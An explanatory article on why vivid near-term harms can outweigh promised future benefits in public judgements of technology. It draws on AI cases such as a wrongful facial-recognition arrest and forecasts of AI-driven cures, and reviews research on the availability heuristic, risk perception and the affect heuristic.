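# Why vivid present harms can outweigh promised benefits in public judgement of technology

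## What does it mean to say that present harms dominate judgement?

People often seem to judge a new technology by the harm it does now and give much less weight to the benefits its makers expect later. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations, and researchers have looked for the pattern in public attitudes to nuclear power, driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI). The strength of the pattern is still disputed, as is whether people who judge this way are making a mistake.

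Two effects of AI illustrate the contrast. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother of five, outside her home in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Facial recognition software had linked a photograph from her social media to a fake ID the thief had used. Lipps spent nearly six months in custody and lost her home and her car. Prosecutors dropped the charges only after bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Most of these details come from the complaint in her $10 million lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

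A cure for Alzheimer's disease is one promised benefit of AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told investors in November 2026 that Alzheimer's, cancer, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that timetable impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 12 years, and much of that time goes on trials and approvals that AI cannot skip (Shrivastav, 2026, *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*). If AI found the right compound three or four years from now, patients might get it about fifteen years from now. Many of those patients are healthy today, and neither they nor anyone else can tell who they will be.

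Lipps's detention is a near-term harm, one that is happening now or that people expect within a few years. She is no longer detained, but the worry now is about similar arrests in the future. The Alzheimer's cure is a promised benefit, a gain that somebody has forecast but that the person judging the technology has not yet experienced. Because this definition depends more on experience than on timing, a medicine that already works for other people can still be only a promised benefit to someone who has never needed it.

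Salience is how strongly something draws attention, which may be because it is vivid or new, has an identifiable victim, or keeps being mentioned. A grandmother who spent Thanksgiving in jail without her dentures is far more salient than a future fall in dementia rates. A heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person answers an easy question in place of a hard one.

Risk perception is how large, likely or serious people judge a danger to be. Research on it, in the words of Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), examines the judgements people make when asked to "characterize and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies." Those judgements are separate from measured rates of harm. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years at over a dozen. Someone who thinks there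 have been thousands and someone who thinks Lipps is the only victim perceive very different risks, and the count is the same for both. (It covers only the cases that came to light, so the true number may well be higher.)

Drawing on his study of 600 years of disputes over inventions, the innovation scholar Calestous Juma argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016) that opposition is strong when the public expects the risks soon and the benefits only in the long run. He also thought that opposition grows when people expect a small group to collect the benefits while the risks fall widely. In an interview with The Conversation, he said the main driving force was the perception of losing income, identity, worldview or power. These other explanations are easy to confuse with the one about timing, but a person who expects a few companies to collect the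 gains from AI may oppose it however soon the gains arrive.

The pair of cases above has the same problem, because Lipps and the future patient differ in much more than date. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) lists several possible reasons why an identified victim moves people more than a "statistical" one, meaning a person known only through a forecast. People judge the identified victim's case after the event, when blame is easier to assign. They may also see helping her as avoiding a loss and saving a statistical life as a gain. Any of these could explain a stronger reaction to Lipps even if nobody cared about the fifteen years.

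A testable definition is that present harms dominate a person's judgement of a technology if a modest increase in the visible harm changes their overall verdict more than an equal increase in the promised benefit, with both measured in, say, lives or years of healthy life.

### Four links that can fail separately

The broad claim bundles together four narrower ones:

- Vivid harms seem more common than they are.
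- Vivid harms colour people's view of the whole technology, its benefits included.
- Vivid harms seem closer in time.
- People mark down benefits that come late.

Any of the four claims could be true while the other three are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The usual explanation for why vivid harms seem common is the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose one group reads about Lipps, a similar group does not, and both guess how many wrongful arrests of this kind have happened. If the guesses are the same, that counts against a link between vividness and perceived frequency. If the readers guess higher, that alone does not show they are exaggerating. A reader who used to think there had been no such arrests, and now guesses a dozen, has become more accurate. Showing that vividness misleads people also requires a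 decent count of actual arrests to compare with the guesses.

The claim about colouring can be tested by looking at what people expect from the technology's other uses. The proposed mechanism is the affect heuristic, in which a person judges both the risk and the benefit of something from one overall good or bad feeling about it. It would count against this if readers of the Lipps story became angrier about facial recognition but still expected just as much from AI in medicine. That could easily happen, because a reader could reasonably put most of the blame on the police and very little on the software. In her complaint, Lipps accuses a detective of failing to investigate properly and the Fargo police of training officers badly. Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* (2026) that police acknowledged errors in the investigation.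 Lipps also spent some of her time in custody while alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct were resolved.

If readers do lower their hopes for medical AI, they might be letting a bad feeling about one use of AI affect what they expect from another. Or they might be inferring, perhaps reasonably, that if police departments misuse AI tools, hospitals probably will too. Separating these explanations would require changing people's feelings without giving them any relevant new information.

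Psychologists use the term psychological distance for how near or far an event feels, regardless of its actual date or place. If vividness makes a harm feel closer in time, a detailed account of an event should make it feel nearer than a dry account that gives the same date. Finding no difference would count against the idea that felt nearness helps explain public judgement. So would finding that the detailed account makes the event feel nearer but doesn't change anyone's opinion of the technology.

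Vividness should affect how people judge benefits as well as harms. A moving film about a patient who recovers her memory, for example, ought to make the cure feel closer. The Scottish economist John Rae made a similar observation about pleasures in 1834, when explaining why people fail to save. He wrote that an object of desire that is actually present excites the attention and gives people a lively idea of the enjoyment it offers (quoted in Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). Vividness therefore favours harms over benefits only if harms are usually more vivid, which is plausible for AI but needs to be shown.

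The remaining link is temporal discounting, which means giving an outcome less weight because it comes later. A clean test would move the Alzheimer's cure from fifteen years away to five, keep everything else about it the same, and check whether people value it more. If they don't, temporal discounting doesn't help explain their judgement.

It is hard to keep everything else fixed because a later promise is usually also more doubtful. Frederick and colleagues separate delay from doubt by using "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future outcome, including uncertainty, and "time preference" for preferring an outcome only because it comes sooner, which is usually called pure time preference. If people would give the cure full weight once they were sure of it, they had discounted it because of doubt rather than delay.

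AI's promised medical benefits are widely doubted. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports Amodei's September 2026 forecast that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. By November he was speaking of less than a decade. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismisses such projections altogether. According to Shrivastav, Vertex evaluated about 50 AI firms tasked with analysing 10,000 compounds, and none of them independently produced a viable drug. Someone who has heard both men might discount most of the promised cure because they doubt it, without being impatient.

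Distrust of the person making the promise is a separate issue. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and that most people think the line about curing cancer "is deceptive." His remedy was to actually cure cancer. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies produce advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. Both remarks appear in Constantin (2026), *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. If the employee is right, a benefit can arrive on schedule and still do little for its supplier's reputation, which no theory of delay can explain.

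### Four kinds of outcome

Anyone forming an overall view of a technology has to combine four kinds of outcome: the harm and the benefit it brings now, and the harm and the benefit it may bring later. The table gives an example of each for AI, with invented weights for two imaginary people, Ann and Ben. Each person multiplies the size of an outcome, adjusted for its likelihood, by the weight they give it.

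| Outcome | Example | Ann's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | A wrongful arrest after a false face match | 3 | 3 |
| Present benefit | Clinical trial reports written in minutes instead of months | 3 | 1 |
| Future harm | A catastrophe caused by advanced AI | 1 | 3 |
| Future benefit | A cure for Alzheimer's | 1 | 1 |

The example of present benefit is a claim from the Anthropic founders' letter to investors. Ann considers timing and gives harms and benefits equal weight, while Ben ignores timing and gives harms three times the weight of benefits.

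Suppose AI does 10 units of harm now and will bring 20 units of benefit later. Ann scores the harm at 30 and the benefit at 20, so she opposes AI. Ben gives the same scores and opposes it too. If a survey asked only for their verdicts, their answers would be identical, and both would appear to let present harms outweigh future benefits.

If the cure were available now, Ann's score for it would rise to 60 and she would change her mind. Ben's score would stay at 20, so he would not. If the cure were still in the future but there were also a possible future catastrophe of 20 units, Ann would count the catastrophe as 20, which is less than she gives to today's much smaller harm. Ben would count it as 60.

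The claim that near-term harms outweigh future benefits in people's judgement is different from the claim that they outweigh future catastrophes. The first is true of both Ann and Ben, but the second is true only of Ann. We can test the first by looking at how people trade a harm against a benefit, but testing the second requires asking them to compare a smaller harm now with a larger one later, and evidence about cures is almost no help there. Vividness might work against the second claim, since a catastrophe that nobody has lived through can still be easy to picture. If the first claim is right, the public may reject technologies that would have done more good than harm, and if the second is right, it may neglect precautions against a disaster.

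The present-benefit row covers benefits people already have, such as electricity from nuclear power stations. People who oppose the stations can hardly be discounting that benefit because it is delayed. The future-benefit row includes only benefits that someone has thought of. When Motorola introduced its mobile phone in the United States in 1983, at $4,000 and with half an hour of talk time, people dismissed it as a toy for the rich. Juma points out that engineers and entrepreneurs later turned phones in Africa into a way to move money, and that nobody could have anticipated such uses in the early 1980s. Since no one had promised mobile banking in 1983, the phone's critics were not discounting it.

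### Describing a judgement and criticising it

Everything so far describes how people judge. The further claim that they judge badly needs a standard of good judgement to measure them against.

Writers on this subject easily slide from describing how people judge to saying how they should. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures as smaller than they are. This both describes a habit and condemns it. Paul Samuelson was more careful. In 1937 he proposed what became the standard formula for weighing outcomes over time, and expressly denied that it had anything to do with welfare. Frederick and colleagues recount that economists soon adopted it both as a description of how people behave and as a guide to what governments should do. Their review finds that people depart from the formula in many ways and do not generally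 regard this as an error.

The four links are not equally open to criticism. Someone who greatly overestimates how many wrongful arrests have happened has made a mistake by a standard that nearly everyone accepts. Lower hopes for medical AI are a mistake if they rest only on anger about an arrest in another field, though it may be hard to establish that they do. A feeling that something is near is harder to call a mistake, because a person can have the feeling and still give the correct date. Caring less about a benefit because it is fifteen years away need not involve any false belief.

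Giving more help to a named victim than to a statistical one is a similar case. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small and colleagues (2007) describe the resources that go to identifiable victims as likely to be "excessive", and note that from a utilitarian perspective people should value lives equally. Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that does the most good in total, whoever receives it. By that standard, the word "excessive" is fair. Someone who believes that a known person in trouble has a special claim on us will reject the standard. Observing how people judge cannot settle which view is right.

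## Why do harms that come easily to mind seem more common?

Hardly anyone knows how many people the police have wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Someone who has to guess might think of Angela Lipps and perhaps one other case and, because these came to mind so quickly, conclude that such arrests are fairly common. This is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named and explored in ten studies in *Availability*.

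People who judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind don't have to recall all the examples, because they can quickly and quite accurately estimate how many they could list. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. For other categories, the participants made the lists. Across 16 categories, the estimates and the real totals had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

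How easily examples come to mind is usually useful evidence of how common something is. Common things are generally easier to remember than rare ones, because repetition strengthens memory. Someone who judges the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances is using a small, rough sample of the town. Ease of recall becomes misleading when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to remember.

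To show this, Tversky and Kahneman recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex (Elizabeth Taylor, say) and 20 less famous people of the other. Some participants wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Mistakes were to be expected because the groups differed by only one name, but people who were guessing would have split about evenly.

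Remembering a list of names heard a minute ago is very different from remembering a lifetime of news about accidents. For real dangers, Tversky and Kahneman relied on everyday observation rather than experiment. They suggested that after passing an overturned car, many readers will have felt for a while that an accident was more likely. They also pointed out that people dwell on very good outcomes, such as winning a sweepstake, and that these should seem too likely for the same reason.

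### Guessing what kills people

Causes of death allow a more realistic test because governments count them. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) recruited 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed people in town. Each participant saw 106 pairs drawn from a list of 41 causes of death. For each pair, they said which cause killed more Americans in a year and how many times more.

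Participants usually picked the deadlier of two causes when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Nearly all of them knew that road accidents killed more people than diabetes, but their average estimate was 356 times as many, when the correct figure was 1.4 times.

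In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. The researchers told one group, as a reference point, that about 50,000 Americans a year died on the roads. The table shows that group's average guesses for nine of the causes, using geometric means to limit the effect of a few huge guesses. The last column shows how many deaths from each cause the local paper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, reported on 184 days spread over a year.

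| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average guess | Deaths reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

Participants overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common ones. They also guessed much higher for some causes than for others that were about equally common. For example, tornadoes and lightning each killed roughly 100 people a year, but participants guessed over five times as many deaths from tornadoes as from lightning. Tornadoes had also received far more coverage.

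Participants overestimated homicide only relative to their other guesses. They guessed less than half the true number of homicides, but this was still about twice what they typically guessed for a cause of death that common.

People's guesses at the absolute number of deaths are not very reliable, because they depend on the reference point. When Lichtenstein and colleagues gave a second group a different one, 1,000 deaths a year from electrocution, that group's guesses were lower for 34 of the 41 causes. But both groups ranked the causes in almost the same order.

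To find out where the errors came from, the researchers asked another 61 people how often they had heard about each cause in the media, and whether anyone they knew had suffered or died from it. The estimates could be predicted mostly from how often people had heard of the cause as a source of suffering and whether they knew someone who had died of it. Newspaper coverage was the best single predictor of the errors, measured as how far a direct estimate lay above or below the usual guess for a cause that common.

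This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't vary what people read. Coverage of tornadoes may have raised the guesses. Or tornadoes may be frightening, so editors print stories about them and students remember them, while the stories themselves have little effect on the guesses. Botulism doesn't fit the coverage explanation well, since the newspaper reported no deaths from it, yet the average guess was nearly 200 times too high.

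Lichtenstein and colleagues also warned 30 students that publicity and ease of imagining distort these judgements, and asked them not to let that happen. The students did no better than 22 others who had received no warning. The warning may have failed because examples that come easily to mind are hard to resist, or because a student who knows that she has probably overestimated tornadoes still doesn't know by how much. It would also have failed if availability had not caused the errors in the first place.

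### Ease of recall or number of examples

Tversky and Kahneman's phrase "ease with which instances come to mind" covers both how easy it feels to recall examples and how many are recalled. Someone who quickly thinks of six wrongful arrests might judge such arrests to be common because the examples came easily or because there were six of them. In ordinary life, ease and number nearly always go together.

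In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people judge by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. *How do People Judge Risk* (Efendić, 2021) recounts that they asked people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertiveness. The people asked for twelve described themselves as less assertive. The explanation was that finding twelve examples is hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive.

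If the same thing happened with technology, asking people to name ten harms of AI could leave them less worried than asking for two. But the finding may well not carry over, because judging one's own character is quite unlike judging how often strangers come to harm. In the experiments on causes of death, the number of examples people recalled has predicted their estimates better than how easily the examples came to mind.

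### People one knows and people in the news

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, objected that researchers had used availability to explain the 1978 results after the event, without deriving predictions from it and testing them. They set out four ways in which a person might decide which of two risks is more common:

- Count the cases among family, friends and acquaintances.
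- Go by how readily the name of the risk comes to mind. The researchers measured this by how often German newspapers mentioned it, and later by how fast each person recognised the name.
- Rely on a roughly accurate sense of how often things happen, blurred by error.
- Use the average for the category, for example that diseases kill more people than natural hazards do.

Each of these gives a numerical prediction. Under the first, the share of people who judge risk A more common than risk B should equal A's share of all the cases of A and B that the group can recall. If a group recalls 30 deaths from heart attacks and 10 from breast cancer, about three quarters of people should say that heart attacks kill more.

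For blurred knowledge, Hertwig and colleagues assumed that errors pull every estimate 10% of the way towards the average for the list. Suppose the average cause kills 1,000 people a year. A cause that kills 10 people would then come out at 109, and one that kills 5,000 at 4,600. People would greatly overestimate the rare cause without having a single vivid memory of it. So high guesses for rare dangers, taken alone, are poor evidence for the availability heuristic. (A pull of 10% is far too weak to account for the guesses about heart disease in the table, though, so something else must have been going on there too.)

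The researchers tested these predictions on 110 students and then on another 80, who made about 30,000 choices in total. Some judged the causes of death from the 1978 study, and others judged cancers or infectious diseases. In 14 comparisons, counting known cases predicted choices best five times, blurred knowledge five times, and readiness of the name three times, with one tie between the first two. Category averages did worst. Newspaper mentions predicted choices between cancers very well, but in the first study they tended to predict the wrong choice for infections. Paying students for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they weren't just being lazy.

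Known cases and imprecise knowledge of death rates explain people's judgements equally well, and it is hard to tell which people rely on because the two give similar answers. The number of deaths people could recall in their own circles had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual death rates. For example, someone who has lost three relatives to heart disease and knows nobody killed by lightning would correctly conclude from those cases that heart disease kills more people.

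In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested another possible explanation, the dread each cause of death aroused. They asked 33 students in Basel about 24 types of cancer, and another 85 about the 41 causes of death from the 1978 study. All the students listed deaths among people they knew. The 85 also counted the deaths they could recall from news, films and novels.

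Where both methods made a prediction, recalled deaths in the students' own circles correctly predicted 74% of choices about which cancer killed more people, against 54% for dread. In the larger study, the figures were 81.5% and 76.7%. Adding the deaths that students remembered from the media made the predictions much worse. The number of media deaths had a correlation of 0.38 with the students' estimates, compared with 0.87 for deaths among people they knew. Pachur and colleagues concluded that encounters with risks in the media played a "negligible role".

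This challenges the idea that news stories make rare harms seem common. If people judge how common a harm is mainly from the people they know, reading about Lipps should barely change how many wrongful arrests they think there have been.

People seem able to remember a disaster without counting it towards the risk at home. The Basel students could recall an average of 126 flood deaths from the media, but their median guess for Switzerland was 15 a year. The official average was zero. They recalled about 14 tornado deaths and guessed that tornadoes killed nobody in Switzerland. They presumably knew that most of the deaths they had seen on television happened abroad.

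The Swiss study does not clearly contradict the American one. In the American study of 1978, press coverage best predicted the *errors* in direct estimates, after adjusting for how common each cause really was. In the Swiss study of 2012, deaths in people's own social circles best predicted the estimates as a whole. Both findings could hold if people learn a roughly correct ranking from their own circles and the news then leads them to rank a few causes too high. There is a hint of this in the Basel figures. Asthma killed more than twice as many people as homicide, but the median guess was 50 for both. The students remembered about 80 homicides from the media and no deaths from asthma. Pachur and colleagues accept that coverage may have contributed in cases like this one, but they found that judgements across the whole list were "relatively sheltered from media biases."

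The two studies also measured media coverage differently. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted what a newspaper had printed, while Pachur and colleagues asked students how many deaths they remembered. Nobody can remember 126 separate flood deaths, so the students' answers must have been very rough, and a rough measure predicts badly even when what it measures matters. News may also raise estimates by making people afraid. If so, holding dread constant, as some of the 2012 analyses did, would hide part of the effect of the news. This can't be the full explanation, because the correlation was already low, at 0.38, before any such adjustment.

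The samples are a bigger worry. Thirty of the 33 students in the cancer study were women, as were 62 of the 85 in the other study, and the average ages were 22 and 25. People that young have known few people who died. The method that predicted best, comparing the deaths a student could recall from each cause, gave an answer for only 25% of the pairs of cancers and 29% of the pairs in the second study. For the rest, a student typically knew of no deaths from either cause, or the same number from each. Older people can recall more deaths and might rely on them more, but these studies can't show whether they do.

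Studies of people other than students support the idea that personal experience affects how common a harm seems. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID-19 risks and prevention decisions* cites research in which doctors were more likely to diagnose a disease, sometimes wrongly, if they had recently seen it in another patient. It also cites studies in which people rated the risk of floods much higher after living through one.

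Neither Hertwig and colleagues nor Pachur and colleagues varied what people recalled, so they could not show that recalling deaths changes people's estimates. Efendić tried to show this with 143 Americans recruited online. For each of 11 causes of death, he asked them to write down either two or eight people from their own circle who had died of it. About half the time, they also saw a picture meant to provoke a feeling, such as one of a car crash. They then estimated the yearly number of deaths from that cause.

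The median estimate was 30,000 when participants were asked to recall eight cases and 25,000 when they were asked to recall two. Schwarz's result would suggest the opposite, because thinking of eight dead acquaintances is surely harder than thinking of two. The pictures made no detectable difference to the estimates, and the effect of recall remained when Efendić controlled for how much media coverage participants thought each risk received.

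Efendić's result doesn't clearly contradict Schwarz's, however. Efendić let people write "zero" and move on, which they did in 63% of the judgements, so they could avoid the struggle that Schwarz's participants went through. People might also have taken the number eight as a hint that such deaths are common. Against that, Efendić found no effect when he looked only at the judgements for which people could recall nobody, although an effect this small would be easy to miss in part of the data. The overall difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and being asked for more cases didn't change how accurate people were.

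The experiment can't show that feelings are unimportant, because its pictures hardly changed them. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the pictures lowered people's ratings by about one point. Most causes of death were already unpleasant to think about.

Homicide again stood out, with a median guess of 145,000 deaths a year when the real number was 19,362. Efendić thinks heavy coverage may explain the overestimate, but he doesn't rule out that participants were thinking of people they knew.

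### Harms known only from the news

All the studies above dealt with familiar dangers, mostly ones people had heard about since childhood, so applying them to a new technology involves some guesswork. For most new technologies, people who try to recall serious harms to anyone they know will think of none. Almost nobody, for example, has a friend whom the police jailed because of a false face match.

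Pachur and colleagues (2012) found that 35% of participants best fitted a rule of first checking for cases in their own circle, then falling back on dread if that gave no answer. Another 32% fitted a blend of the two. There was little sign that people fell back on cases remembered from the media. If judgements of technology work the same way, the story of Lipps might make many readers angry or afraid without becoming a case they count when they guess the number of arrests. Any rise in their guesses would then come from that anger or fear.

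However, the news may matter more for new technologies than it did in Basel. A Swiss student can weigh a story about a flood against what they already know about Swiss rivers, whereas a story about facial recognition may be the only thing a reader knows about the technology. The students could also dismiss foreign floods because the geography was different. A reader in Ohio can't so easily dismiss an arrest for a crime in North Dakota, because police in Ohio could be using similar software.

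Personal experience could also make people more optimistic. Someone who uses a translation app every week has often seen AI work without serious harm. If cases from people's own lives influence their judgement most, regular users should think serious failures are rare, whatever they read. This is an extrapolation, because Pachur and colleagues asked about deaths, not about occasions when nothing went wrong.

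Suppose a survey found that people guess there have been 500 wrongful arrests, when reporters know of little more than a dozen. People could overestimate this much even without the influence of vivid stories. As Hertwig and colleagues point out, nobody can guess a number below zero, so errors about very rare events tend to be on the high side. A better test would copy the comparison between tornadoes and lightning by asking about both wrongful arrests and a dull software failure that is just as rare and gets little coverage. If people guessed 500 for both, vividness would not explain the overestimate.

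People cannot recall cases of a harm that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead try to imagine a story leading from the present to the event. On this account, people judge the event nearly impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind, and likely if they think of one compelling story. Tversky and Kahneman offered no experiment for this part of the theory, but they quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently been through as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about.

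By this account, someone who has never pictured an AI catastrophe will think it too unlikely to worry about, while someone who has just watched a convincing film about one may think it quite probable. The heuristic can therefore predict either too little fear or too much, so a researcher who wanted to test it would first have to find out what people were picturing.

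## Why does fear of a technology lower its perceived benefits?

A person can know that cars kill far more people than nuclear power stations do and still think the power stations are more dangerous. People judge how risky something is only partly by how many deaths they think it causes.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power, on nine qualities. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or instinctively dread it.

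Many of the ratings went together. If people thought a hazard was new, for instance, they usually also thought that science understood it poorly. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds such groups of ratings and replaces each group with a single dimension. In the 1978 data, two dimensions captured 80% of the variation. One is dread risk, a danger felt to be catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for dangers that are new, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood both by scientists and by the people exposed. (The boundary between the two has moved. In 1978 involuntary and uncontrollable risks went mainly with unfamiliarity, and later studies grouped them with dread.)

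Nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans from an online labour market (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Nuclear power had dropped to tenth of the 30 items for unfamiliarity, but participants still dreaded it most. The table compares it with X-rays and cars. All ratings run from 1 to 7 except judged risk, for which 33 of the participants scored the least risky item 10 and the others in proportion.

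| Quality | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Fatal if something goes wrong | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Judged risk | 64 | 20 | 50 |

X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, and participants thought the people exposed understood them about equally poorly. But participants dreaded X-rays much less than nuclear power and judged them less than a third as risky.

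They also judged nuclear power riskier than cars, although they were told to consider the risk of dying. This may not be a mistake, because a count of past deaths leaves out a worse accident that could still happen. Someone who thinks such an accident is fairly likely could rank nuclear power first on expected deaths alone. But they would have to expect an extraordinarily deadly accident, because American roads kill tens of thousands of people every year.

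Together the two dimensions accounted for about 60% of the differences in judged risk. People judged more dreaded hazards to be riskier but, surprisingly, at a given level of dread they judged less familiar hazards to be less risky. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight qualities constant, people did judge newer hazards to be riskier. That estimate is shaky because the nine qualities overlap and there were only 30 items, so I would put more weight on dread.

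### Do people who see more risk see less benefit?

In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that the more risk people saw in an activity, the less benefit they tended to see in it. The strength of this link depended on how strongly people liked or disliked the activity.

Fear of a technology lowers its perceived benefits, even though actual risks and benefits tend to go together, if they are related at all. Societies usually ban things that are both very dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain tend to be useful. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) argue that people use one overall feeling to judge both risk and benefit, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic. Someone who dislikes pesticides therefore concludes that they are very risky and not much use.

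The negative correlation doesn't always appear. Fox-Glassman and Weber had one group rate the risks of the 30 items and another group rate the benefits, and found no correlation. Slovic and colleagues cite the 1978 study as showing a negative correlation, but Fox-Glassman and Weber say that it also found no significant correlation.

Using separate groups can't be the whole reason. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked 575 Swedish adults about 64 activities and found a correlation of −0.86 when different people rated risk and benefit, and −0.85 when the same people rated both. But such a correlation depends heavily on which activities are listed. Their list included taking ecstasy, playing chess and reading a book. Most people would say that ecstasy is riskier than a book and less beneficial, and they could reach that view without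 relying on their feelings. The 1978 list has more items like police work and fire fighting, which are dangerous and plainly useful.

Comparing different people's views of one technology is more informative. If people who think mobile phones are safer also think they are more useful, the nature of phones can't explain the pattern, because everyone is rating the same phones.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, compared hurried and unhurried judgments by 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia, who rated 23 items. About half the students could take as long as they liked. The others had a 5.2-second countdown, and then the computer beeped until they answered. If people use feelings as a quick substitute for analysis, hurrying them should strengthen the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived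 benefit.

The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was more negative among the hurried students, averaging −0.37 across the 23 items, compared with −0.12 among the unhurried students. Alcohol showed the largest change, from 0.07 to −0.71. Nuclear power went from −0.07 to −0.30, though with so few students neither figure is clearly different from zero. Finucane and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases. These correlations averaged −0.33 for the unhurried students and −0.45 for the hurried ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

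The time pressure was also quite mild, since students with the clock took about 4.4 seconds over each risk rating and the others took about 5.5. Losing about a second seems unlikely to have cut short much careful analysis, so the clock may have worked mainly by making students tense. The unhurried students, who were more like people forming a considered opinion, showed hardly any link between risk and benefit for most items.

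### Changing one judgement and watching the other

Finucane and colleagues then tried to change people's judgements directly. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a paragraph about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the student's group, all three paragraphs argued that the risk was high, the risk was low, the benefit was high, or the benefit was low.

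The low-risk paragraph on nuclear power, for example, described federal inspectors and plants built to resist accidents, but did not discuss the benefits of nuclear power. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the three technologies and four kinds of paragraph, the rating that the paragraph did not address moved in the predicted direction in 10 of 12 cases.

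Individual students were much less consistent. Only half the paragraphs changed the rating they were meant to change. When a paragraph did, the other rating moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The effect is therefore a group tendency that many people don't show on a given occasion.

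In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment using the original paragraphs with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that each paragraph did *not* address.

| What people read | Rating not addressed | Predicted change | Actual change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
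| The risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Efendić and colleagues also calculated the same correlation as Finucane and colleagues, between the changes in the two ratings across the 12 combinations of technology and paragraph. It was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.74 in the original study. These correlations measure how closely the 12 group results fit a straight line, not how large the effect is. Reading that a technology is dangerous lowered its judged benefit by about one point out of ten.

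Three of the four predictions held up well and the fourth failed. People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their ratings of its benefit, but they did not come to see it as riskier. There were signs of this in the original study, where both exceptions were low-benefit paragraphs. Perhaps people aren't upset to hear that something is not very useful, or perhaps they have noticed that things with little use are seldom dangerous.

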